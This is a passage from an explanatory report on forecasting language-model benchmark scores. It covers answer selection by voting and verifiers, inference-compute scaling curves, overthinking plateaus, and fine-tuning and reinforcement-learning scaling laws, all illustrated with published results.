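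The corrections also make it less clear what the October estimate measured. If the answer key is wrong, correct solutions count as failures, so a hundred extra samples can't be used to tell whether a problem is faulty or too hard. The 290 problems included 125 that no run had solved, and by Epoch's later count the original 300 included 128 faulty ones, but it isn't clear from the totals how many problems were in both groups. If the faults were spread evenly, about four of the ten problems that received extra attempts would have been faulty. The real number may well have been higher, because faulty problems are more likely than sound ones to go unsolved.

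So the 70% estimate may have been roughly right for the original edition, errors included, and still have understated how much sound mathematics the models could do. To find out, someone would have to run GPT-5 and the other models of October 2025 on the corrected problems, with as many attempts as before. When a group of problems has no successes, a cheaper first step is to have a mathematician check a few of the answers before paying for another hundred samples.

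## Choosing which answer to submit

A system that has to submit one of its own samples cannot get a problem right unless at least one of those samples is right. Coverage is therefore an upper bound on the selected score. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success on a problem as a product:

P(submitted answer is right) = P(some sample is right) × P(the system picks a right one, if there is one)

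The first factor rises with the number of samples, while the second tends to fall because the newly covered problems are ones the model rarely solves, with one right answer among many wrong ones. In the MATH experiment by Brown and colleagues, going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage by more than 15 points. Among three common ways of choosing an answer, the largest improvement in score was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

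### Exact checks

An exact check accepts every right answer and no wrong one, so the selected score equals coverage. On the invented benchmark with three kinds of problem, 100 samples solve practically all of the easy half and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, of the long shots:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.634 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.69

A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, comes closest to this ideal. It does not accept invalid proofs, but it may reject or time out on valid ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this does less harm than accepting an invalid proof, since the system can keep sampling until a valid proof passes. If the checker failed to accept half of the valid proofs, a problem the model rarely solves would need about twice as many samples.

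Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For forecasting a benchmark score, they are an exact verifier only if the system can run the same tests that will grade it. A program that passes those tests counts as solving the problem, even if it has a bug they miss. If the system sees only a few public tests and the benchmark grades on hidden ones, the public tests are an imperfect verifier.

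Even the grading tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program, so a system with many attempts can pass some of them by luck. They also found that for 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems they could check, the tests rejected solutions that the benchmark lists as correct.

### Majority vote

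Most questions have no such check. The simplest substitute is to draw many samples, extract the final answer from each and submit the most common one. This is called a majority vote, although the winner doesn't need a majority. A right answer that appears in 30% of samples wins if no wrong answer appears in more than 10%.

A vote can do much better than a single sample when the model's wrong answers are spread across many different answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* analysed 256 attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 MATH problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, and the vote was right 45% of the time. More than half the attempts were right on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came on problems where the right answer had no majority.

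The same experiment shows the limit of voting. As samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, drawing more samples doesn't correct the vote. The score therefore approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is right, which the paper calls the *modal ceiling*. In this experiment, the vote's score levelled off by about 64 samples, while coverage kept rising to 88%. A stronger model has a higher ceiling. On GSM8K, the vote's score levelled off at 87% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 97% for the 70-billion-parameter one, although coverage was above 99% for both.

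More votes can lower the score on a given problem. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote of three samples is then right 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

How soon the vote settles depends on the runner-up. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if the most common answer has probability p₁ and its rivals have probabilities p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance that N votes fail to pick it is at most

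Σ exp( −N × (√p₁ − √pₖ)² )

where the sum runs over the rivals. With one serious rival, a favourite at 50% against 10% is 99% sure to win after about 30 samples. At 30% against 25%, the formula guarantees the same certainty only after about 2,000, though fewer would do in practice. A vote that is still drifting upwards at 100 samples may thus have some close contests left to settle, but each of them can settle on a wrong answer.

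On the three-group benchmark, the result of a vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, which can't be determined from the success rates. In the easy group, the model gives the right answer 50% of the time. If its wrong answers there are scattered, the right answer wins almost every vote, and the score is about 50%. The long shots add nothing, provided that the model gives some particular wrong answer to each more than one time in a hundred. But if the model makes the same mistake every time it fails on an easy problem, the right and wrong answers are equally likely to win the vote, and the score is about 25%, no better than with a single sample. To forecast a vote, we need the answers themselves as well as a record of which were right.

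Voting also works only when correct answers match. Two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, which splits the vote between them. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) instead used a symbolic checker on causal-reasoning problems. On one task, the checker gave high scores to 95.5% of correct attempts and 2.1% of wrong ones. On another, it gave them to 45.1% and 6.1%, so a checker's error rates on one task are a poor guide to those on another.

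*When More Sampling Hurts* describes a second limit, the *correlation ceiling*, which is easy to confuse with the first but concerns measurement. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because they share its difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between them, n attempts per problem carry as much information about a model's general accuracy as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. In the data from Brown and colleagues ρ was between 0.4 and 0.6, so even 10,000 attempts per problem were worth only about two. Suppose a forecaster uses the 50 public problems to estimate how Model M, with its 52% score, does on problems of that kind. One attempt at each gives a standard error of about 7 points, and unlimited attempts would only reduce it to about 5, because 50 problems are a small sample of problems. The limit doesn't apply to the score on those same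 50 problems, which repeated attempts can measure as precisely as anyone likes.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

A learned verifier is a model trained to estimate whether a sample is right. It can pick out a rare right answer that a vote would miss, but it will also accept some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts a right sample with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the model is right with probability p. Then each sample has probability a = τp of being both right and accepted, and probability s = τp + f(1 − p) of being accepted at all. If the system submits an accepted sample at random, and nothing when there are none, Iyengar shows that its chance of success after N independent samples is

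(a/s) × [ 1 − (1 − s)^N ]

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted samples that are correct. Drawing more samples doesn't change this share, so it is the ceiling on the expected score for that problem.

Take a verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and give it 100 samples per problem on the invented benchmark.

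| Kind of problem | a | s | a/s | Chance of an acceptance | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (half) | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Long shots (30%) | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.503 | 0.866 | 0.435 |
| Impossible (20%) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.634 | 0 |

The selected score is 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.3 × 0.435, or about 63%. An error rate of 1% sounds harmless, and on the easy problems it is. On the long shots there are 99 wrong samples for each right one, so the verifier accepts almost as many wrong samples as right ones. Here is what happens at other budgets:

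| Samples per problem | Exact check | Vote (errors scatter) | Imperfect verifier: right | Imperfect verifier: wrong answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 50% | 52% | 5% |
| 100 | 69% | 50% | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 50% | 65% | 35% |

At ten samples this verifier is nearly as good as an exact check, so a forecaster who tested it only at that budget would wrongly expect it to stay that good at larger ones. Iyengar found the same problem with real samples and a simulated verifier. A power law fitted to the first 32 samples per problem missed the selected score by 7.6 points on average at budgets of up to 8,192 samples, because its predictions kept rising after the score had levelled off. The formula above, fitted to the same samples, missed by 1.9 points. The gap was much smaller with real public tests on CodeContests, where the average error was 2.8 points for the power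 law and 2.1 for the formula.

Stroebl and colleagues tested the effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used its ordinary unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to judge whether the programs were actually correct. Programs that passed the unit tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, the passing programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let those models catch up. Wrong submissions also became more common as attempts increased because, as the table shows, easy problems get a right answer early and later acceptances come from the hard ones.

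They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when wrong submissions are penalized. With a penalty four times the reward for a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so this matters only for forecasting scores on those that do, or for forecasting how useful a system will be outside the benchmark.

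In Iyengar's figures for the same benchmark, the ordinary tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This doesn't contradict the earlier point about weak and strong models, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. For illustration, if the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, about 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are right, compared with about 88% of the weak one's. By either measure the error rate depends on the model, so a rate measured on this year's model can't simply be carried over to next year's.

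Asking several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Of the wrong answers to MATH problems that Iyengar examined, a third were judged correct by at least six of eight language models. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the MATH score by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, where the judges agreed less on wrong answers, the majority vote added 4.8 points at 64 samples.

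Many systems skip the accept-or-reject step and submit the sample with the highest score. This is unreliable when there are many samples, because a single wrong one with an unusually high score can become the submitted answer. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), submitting the top-scoring of 128 samples did more than 10 points worse on average than taking a vote weighted by score.

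### Voting and verifiers on the same samples

A fair comparison has to give every method the same samples. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI, is the best-known early comparison of this kind. It compared voting with two learned verifiers. The *outcome* verifier gives a whole solution one score, and the *process* verifier scores each step. The researchers trained the process verifier on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps.

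| Test | Samples per problem | Vote | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 recent exam questions | 100 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |
| MATH | 1,860 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |

On the exam questions, the outcome verifier beat the vote by about six questions, which could be luck, and the process verifier beat it by about 27. On MATH, the process verifier's advantage also grew with the number of samples, whereas a vote stops improving once it has settled on the model's most common answer to each question.

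Later results are less favourable to verifiers at small budgets. *SCAN* (2025) tested several process verifiers on eight samples per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics. Choosing answers by vote averaged 68.7% across four benchmarks, while three of the verifiers averaged between 69.0% and 69.3%. Those three beat the vote by 1.4 to 2.9 points on OlympiadBench, the hardest benchmark, but on MATH they ranged from 1.3 points worse to 0.3 points better.

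*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) helps to explain the difference. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, its verifier cut the rate of wrong choices from 24.7% under voting to 3.1%, with 32 samples per problem. The verifier helped only on problems where right answers were in the minority, because voting was already nearly perfect where most samples were right. These percentages exclude problems on which all the samples were right or all were wrong, so the gain on a whole benchmark would be smaller.

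A verifier may also succeed by solving the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared five verifiers on one fixed set of candidate answers to questions about videos. On the TempCompass benchmark, a verifier built on a different model beat voting by 7.9 points. The paper recommends counting only choices from the candidate set, because a strong verifier could otherwise supply an answer that the model that generated the candidates never produced. The score would then partly reflect the verifier's own ability and could exceed the generating model's coverage.

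No method of choosing an answer is best on every benchmark. In Iyengar's comparison, submitting the answer with the best combined score from a group of verifiers got 86% to 93% on MATH problems, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method got about 43%, worse than a single judgement.

### Ask about checking before budget

A forecaster should first find out how the system can check its answers, and then how many samples its budget allows. If the system can run the grader or an equally exact check, the coverage curve gives the forecast. If it has an imperfect verifier, the forecaster needs the rates at which that verifier accepts right and wrong answers, preferably on problems of varying difficulty. If it can only vote among its samples, the forecaster should estimate the share of problems whose most common answer is right.

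A small trial on problems with known answers can supply these numbers. Iyengar used such trials, typically with 32 samples per problem, to choose how to divide a budget between sampling and checking. On problems outside the trial, his choices came within 0.8 points of the best available, while every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. The right choice can also change with the budget. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single attempt with a verifier lowered the score from 32.5% to 25.1%, but filtering helped when there were more attempts. The single-attempt score fell because the verifier rejected correct fixes, leaving nothing to submit.

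Model M has a million tokens per problem and one submission. If an attempt takes 20,000 tokens, the model can make 50 attempts. Python may let it check some answers exactly, for instance by substituting a solution back into an equation, and on those problems more attempts will keep helping. On the rest it has to submit the most common answer, and 50 attempts will already have settled which answer that is for most of them. If the most common answer is right on 60% of the public problems, a forecast near 60% is reasonable for the held-back ones, even if coverage is 80%. Doubling the token budget to get more votes should barely change that forecast.

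## Longer reasoning and repeated revision

Model M could use its whole million tokens on one long attempt at a problem instead of 50 separate attempts. The later part of a long attempt can use what the earlier part found, while an independent sample can't use anything found in the other samples.

### Three ways to extend an attempt

The simplest way to extend a model's reasoning is a longer *chain of thought*, the working that it writes before its answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model can build on an intermediate result or go back and correct a contradiction. The second way is revision, in which the model drafts a complete answer, is given an error message, a failed test or just its own draft, and writes another. In the third, the harness directs a search. In *beam search*, for instance, it samples several possible first steps from the model, scores them with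 a verifier, keeps the best few and samples several continuations of each.

In Epoch AI's example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time, independent attempts would take more than 10,000 steps for each success, while a model that could recognise and redo each wrong step would need about 20. But a model that can't recognise its mistakes will build the rest of its solution on the first one. Because gains from repeated sampling slow once the easy problems are solved, *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that further gains have to come from using more compute on individual answers.

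### Revising an answer or starting again

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared revision with independent sampling on 500 MATH problems. Prompting a model to correct itself had mostly failed in earlier work, so they fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S* to do it. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers to a problem, followed by a right one. At each step of the test, the model saw its four most recent answers and wrote another. Its accuracy kept rising beyond the fourth revision.

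Because the histories used in training contained only wrong answers, the model changed about 38% of the right answers it was given to wrong ones. The researchers therefore chose an answer from the whole chain of revisions, by vote or with a verifier, instead of taking the last one. With that change, revising in sequence narrowly beat drawing the same number of independent samples.

The best method depended on the difficulty of the problem. On easy problems, the model did best with one long chain of revisions, probably because its first attempt was nearly right. On harder problems, it did best with several chains, which let it try different approaches. On the hardest, extra computation barely helped. By choosing the mix to suit the difficulty, Snell and colleagues could beat independent sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate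 difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

Beam search had a similar weakness to picking the top-scoring sample. It beat independent sampling at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones. On easy problems, more search lowered accuracy, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly, some of them padded with repetitive steps.

*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found less benefit from revision. Two open reasoning models, QwQ and R1-Distill-32b, revised their own answers up to 40 times, but independent samples raised coverage much more for the same number of tokens. Revision improved R1-Distill-32b's final answers up to about 10,000 tokens, but not after that. Snell and colleagues had trained their model specifically to revise, which may explain the difference. Token counts also understate the compute that revision uses, since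 each new token takes more compute when the model has a long history to process.

McFadyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with leading models that could use tools on some of the benchmarks. They kept the total number of tokens constant and either gave them all to one run or divided them among ten runs.

| Benchmark | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
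|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, starting over took little compute and helped. On the other three, the model has to run commands or programs before it can make progress, and a tenth of the budget often wasn't enough. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into ten runs. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. The ten-run scores measure coverage, the share of problems on which at least one run succeeds, rather than the score after selecting one answer. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, a score above the median counts as a success.

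### OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics contest

Forecasters began to take long reasoning seriously in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. A chart in the announcement plotted o1's pass@1 on AIME, a contest for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, against the compute it used while answering. The score rose steadily along a logarithmic compute axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples of compute.

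OpenAI published a chart of o1's performance without numbers on an axis. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated from the chart that using 100 times the compute raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026). A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so each doubling added an average of about nine percentage points.

OpenAI also published o1's scores with many samples per problem. One sample scored 74%, a vote among 64 scored 83%, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scoring function scored 93%. The vote took six doublings of compute to add nine points, about as much as longer reasoning had added with one doubling. The higher starting score explains only part of this difference, since in log-odds the vote gained 0.09 per doubling and the learned scorer 0.15, against 0.42 for longer reasoning.

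Simple repetition, however, can produce a curve of the same shape. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord pointed out that Brown and colleagues' coverage curves for repeated sampling also look straight between about 20% and 80% on a logarithmic axis. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) made the same comparison with a system that sampled thousands of programs per puzzle. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force but thought the chart gave little evidence of it.

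### Fitting a line and fitting an S-curve

The usual formula for such a chart is a straight line:

score = a + b × log₂(compute)

Here b is the number of points that each doubling adds, and a sets the height of the line. Ord found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the hardest MATH problems followed a line of this form as the model generated more tokens.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a possible reason. The institute looked at the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed for each of 289 software and hacking tasks, and found that this number rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Each doubling of human time multiplied the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that need 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, 100,000 to a million, and one to ten million. Each tenfold increase in the token budget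 then brings the same number of new tasks within reach, so the score rises in a straight line on the logarithmic axis.

The line has to bend eventually because scores stop at 0% and 100%. If o1's line continued at nine points per doubling, it would go from 80% to 100% with less than five times more compute. The *logistic* curve avoids this by making the log-odds, instead of the score, rise in a straight line:

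score = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β × log₂(compute)))

Each doubling now adds β to the log-odds of a right answer. o1's rise from 20% to 80% added 2.77 to the log-odds over 6.6 doublings, so its β is 0.42, and each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.52.

| Score before doubling | Score after | Gain on the logistic curve | Gain on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4% | 4.4 points | 9.0 points |
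| 50% | 60.3% | 10.3 points | 9.0 points |
| 90% | 93.2% | 3.2 points | 9.0 points |

The straight line and the logistic curve nearly agree in the middle of the range, which is why a straight line fits so many published charts, but they diverge near the ends. At the budget where the straight line reaches 100%, the logistic curve is at 91%. On the logistic curve, going from 80% to 99% takes about 200 times more compute.

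The logistic curve still assumes that the score can approach 100%. If faulty or impossible problems impose a ceiling c, the numerator becomes c instead of 1, and the early part of the curve says little about what c is. These two curves start at the same score and agree again two doublings later:

| Doublings of compute | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 28.1% |
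| 2 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 56.3% |

On a benchmark of 200 problems, the difference after one doubling is about one problem. After six doublings it is 38.

### Larger budgets in 2025 and 2026

Later measurements included numbers on the axis. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that gave models up to 50 million tokens per hacking task. Each doubling of the token budget raised the score by about the same number of points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. The long runs cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

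Other benchmarks rise at very different rates. Dividing the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured by the number of doublings gives a slope for each one:

| Benchmark | Range of budgets (tokens) | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1–10 million | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3–10 million | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000–5 million | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16–30 million | 0.3 |
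| HealthBench | 16,000–10 million | 0.03 |

TerminalBench has a small total gain, but its slope is close to that of FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, which is consistent with small gains at the top of the range if most of the improvement came at lower budgets.

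Token budgets also affect estimates of progress over time. AISI measures a model's *time horizon*, here meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 80% reliability. For the best models on its hacking tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

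The compute needed to reach a given score falls quickly. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and by December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold while the number of tokens fell almost ninefold. Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls five- to tenfold per year. It warns that benchmarks may overstate this decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

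### Plateaus and overthinking

Lengthening a single chain of thought can stop improving the score much sooner. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of reasoning in two open models of the same size, R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems. If a model began to finish before the set length, their program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Once the reasoning reached that length, the program made the model answer.

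| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

A forecaster who had seen only the first three rows would have predicted about 62% for R1-32B at 16,000 tokens, seven points too high. The logistic curve gives the same prediction as the straight line, because the score is too far below 100% for that limit to explain the error.

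The table is better evidence that the gains stop than that accuracy falls, because R1-32B's drop of 0.9 points after its peak is about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues do describe one way accuracy can fall. On a counting problem, the model reached the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, then changed it to 198 to correct a supposed overcount. They also found that when the model set its own reasoning length, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because models tend to reason longer on harder problems.

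Other work with open models also shows a plateau. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the same "Wait" trick raised an AIME score from 50% to 57% before the gains flattened, and that the model's context window also limited how far the trick could be taken. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) probed six open models for an answer at successive points in their reasoning. On average, 64% of the tokens came after the point of highest accuracy, and by the end accuracy had fallen by 5.6 to 13.4 points. A real system would recover less than this by stopping early, because the best stopping point was picked in hindsight, using correct answers that the system wouldn't have.

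Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to make accuracy fall with longer reasoning, and found a clear fall. In their simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and must work out how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but right only 85–90% of the time with more. DeepSeek R1 gave five answers to each question, and with five distractions its accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this fall, because the comparison is between answers to the same question. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, though, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026)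 describes a rise followed by a fall as the common pattern, but the arithmetic results are a reason not to assume a fall on every benchmark.

Scores are more likely to plateau on knowledge questions, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) argues, because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. That may be why every model's score on HealthBench levelled off within 16,000 tokens, though McFadyen and colleagues suspect that their harness and the grading may also have contributed.

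Their own curves could not have fallen, because a right submission counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last submission, results dropped on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

### Better models and later plateaus

The main reply to this evidence is that where a plateau occurs depends on the model and can change. R1-32B and s1-32B are the same size but were trained differently, and between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens R1-32B gained a point while s1-32B lost one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues levelled off earlier than most of the newer models. AISI says that extra budget rarely changed its hacking results until about November 2025, because models lost track of what they were doing. Models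 can also be trained specifically to benefit from longer reasoning. *e3* (2025) found that models trained this way kept improving beyond the length they had trained on.

Newer models don't always plateau later, however. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 stages, both the oldest and the newest of five models levelled off within 100 million tokens. The oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the stages.

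Runs can also end for reasons unrelated to the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, when models weren't told whether their answers were right, 94% of runs ended this way and 6% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out of tokens. Raising the limit would help only the runs that run out of tokens, unless the harness also gave the model a reason to try something else.

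### Borrowing another model's curve

The first obstacle to predicting the next model's score from a published curve is the missing scale on the compute axis. A chart like o1's shows roughly how much the score rises with a hundredfold increase in compute, but not whether the axis starts at a thousand tokens or a million, so nobody can place another model's budget on it. Ord adds that two models are comparable only where their budgets overlap, which o1's and o3's did not on ARC-AGI.

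Even when the axis is labelled, the slope may not carry over to another model or harness. Among models using the same harness on FrontierMath, the gain from a larger budget varied by ±11.0 points, almost as much as the average gain. Changing the harness can also change the curve, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Model M's predicted score depends heavily on which slope the forecaster uses. M scores 52% with 20,000 tokens, and a single attempt using the full million would be 5.6 doublings longer. The logistic curve predicts 92% with o1's slope on AIME, about 70% with the average slope on FrontierMath, and about 54% with the average slope on SWE-Bench Pro. All three slopes were measured on other models. Running M on the public problems at 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tokens would measure its own slope over two doublings, and checking why each run ended would show whether a larger limit could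 have made any difference.

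## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and test-time training

Further training changes a model's weights, unlike drawing more samples or reasoning for longer. This alters the model's chance of solving each problem in one sample. Pass@1 usually rises on the kind of problem the model trained on, but coverage may rise or fall, so a forecaster has to predict them separately.

### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

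Fine-tuning requires problems with solutions written by people or a stronger model. The model predicts each solution token by token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the solution's tokens more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which can amount to as little as 0.19% of a one-billion-parameter model.

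Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, looked for a formula that predicts the result from the size of the model and the amount of tuning data. They tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation, and settled on:

L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

L is the tuned model's error in predicting the reference text, X is the size of the model and D is the number of tuning examples. E is the error that would remain however large X and D became, and A, α and β are constants fitted for each task. X can also stand for the amount of pretraining data, the text from which the model first learned. Their fitted exponents for full tuning give these reductions in the part of the error above E:

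| Task | Doubling the model's size | Doubling the pretraining data | Doubling the tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| English–Chinese translation | 21% | 11% | 9% |
| Summarisation | 15% | 7% | 6% |

Because the terms for model size and number of examples multiply, doubling the examples removes the same share of this error from a small model as from a large one. On English–German translation, matching the gain from doubling the model's size would take about 11 times as many examples. Extra examples helped even less with LoRA, and increasing the number of added weights barely helped.

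The researchers fitted the formula to models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested it on the 16-billion-parameter model. Most of the errors were small, but the error was large for LoRA on English–Chinese translation. That fit used only four model sizes, and the 16-billion-parameter model had trained poorly.

The greater difficulty for a benchmark forecaster is that L measures *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns the correct text a lower probability, so a second step has to convert it into a share of problems solved. Even for translation, the reliability of that step depended on the tuning method. Across model sizes on English–German, the correlation between perplexity and translation quality was −0.99 with LoRA but only −0.18 with full tuning. The formula is good evidence that returns to tuning data diminish, but it can't predict what Model M would score after 10,000 more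 examples.

Tuning on one kind of problem can also lower scores on others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tuned two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B got worse in every domain outside mathematics. Qwen3-14B got worse in many of them but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, probably because the solutions came from its own model family and resembled what it would have written.

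### Forecasting the first successes

On some hard benchmarks every existing model scores at chance, so there is no curve to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used small tuning runs to forecast when scores would begin to rise. They described each model by its pretraining loss L, its average error in predicting ordinary text, and treated the score as flat until that loss falls below some value E:

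score = floor + slope × max(E − L, 0)

Fine-tuning on the task raises E, which means that weaker models start to succeed, and more examples raise it further. With D examples, the turning point followed

E(D) = k × (ln D)^a + C

where k, a and C are fitted constants. The researchers took saved stages of a 3-billion-parameter model, tuned each on several different amounts of data, and fitted the constants to the results. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The resulting E is a forecast of the loss at which a model will begin to succeed without any tuning.

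The test used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast turning point was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in units of loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the method could forecast this point using models trained with less than a quarter of the compute of the first successful model. On GSM8K, the first successful model used 3.9 times as much training compute as the models the method needed, and on two language tests it used about twice as much. OpenAI had forecast scores from models with a thousandth of the compute, but on tasks where those models had already begun to succeed.

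Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. On APPS, a hard programming benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 0.16% of problems. They estimated that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). This kind of forecast gives the point at which a score will start to rise from near zero, but not how fast it will rise afterwards.

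### The S-shaped curve of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a grader, but no written solutions. In a common version, the model makes, say, 16 attempts at a problem. If four are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The training program subtracts this average from each reward, leaving +0.75 for right attempts and −0.25 for wrong ones. It then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, all 16 attempts will fail about 98% of the time.

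Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) finding out how scores grow during such training. Their formula is:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

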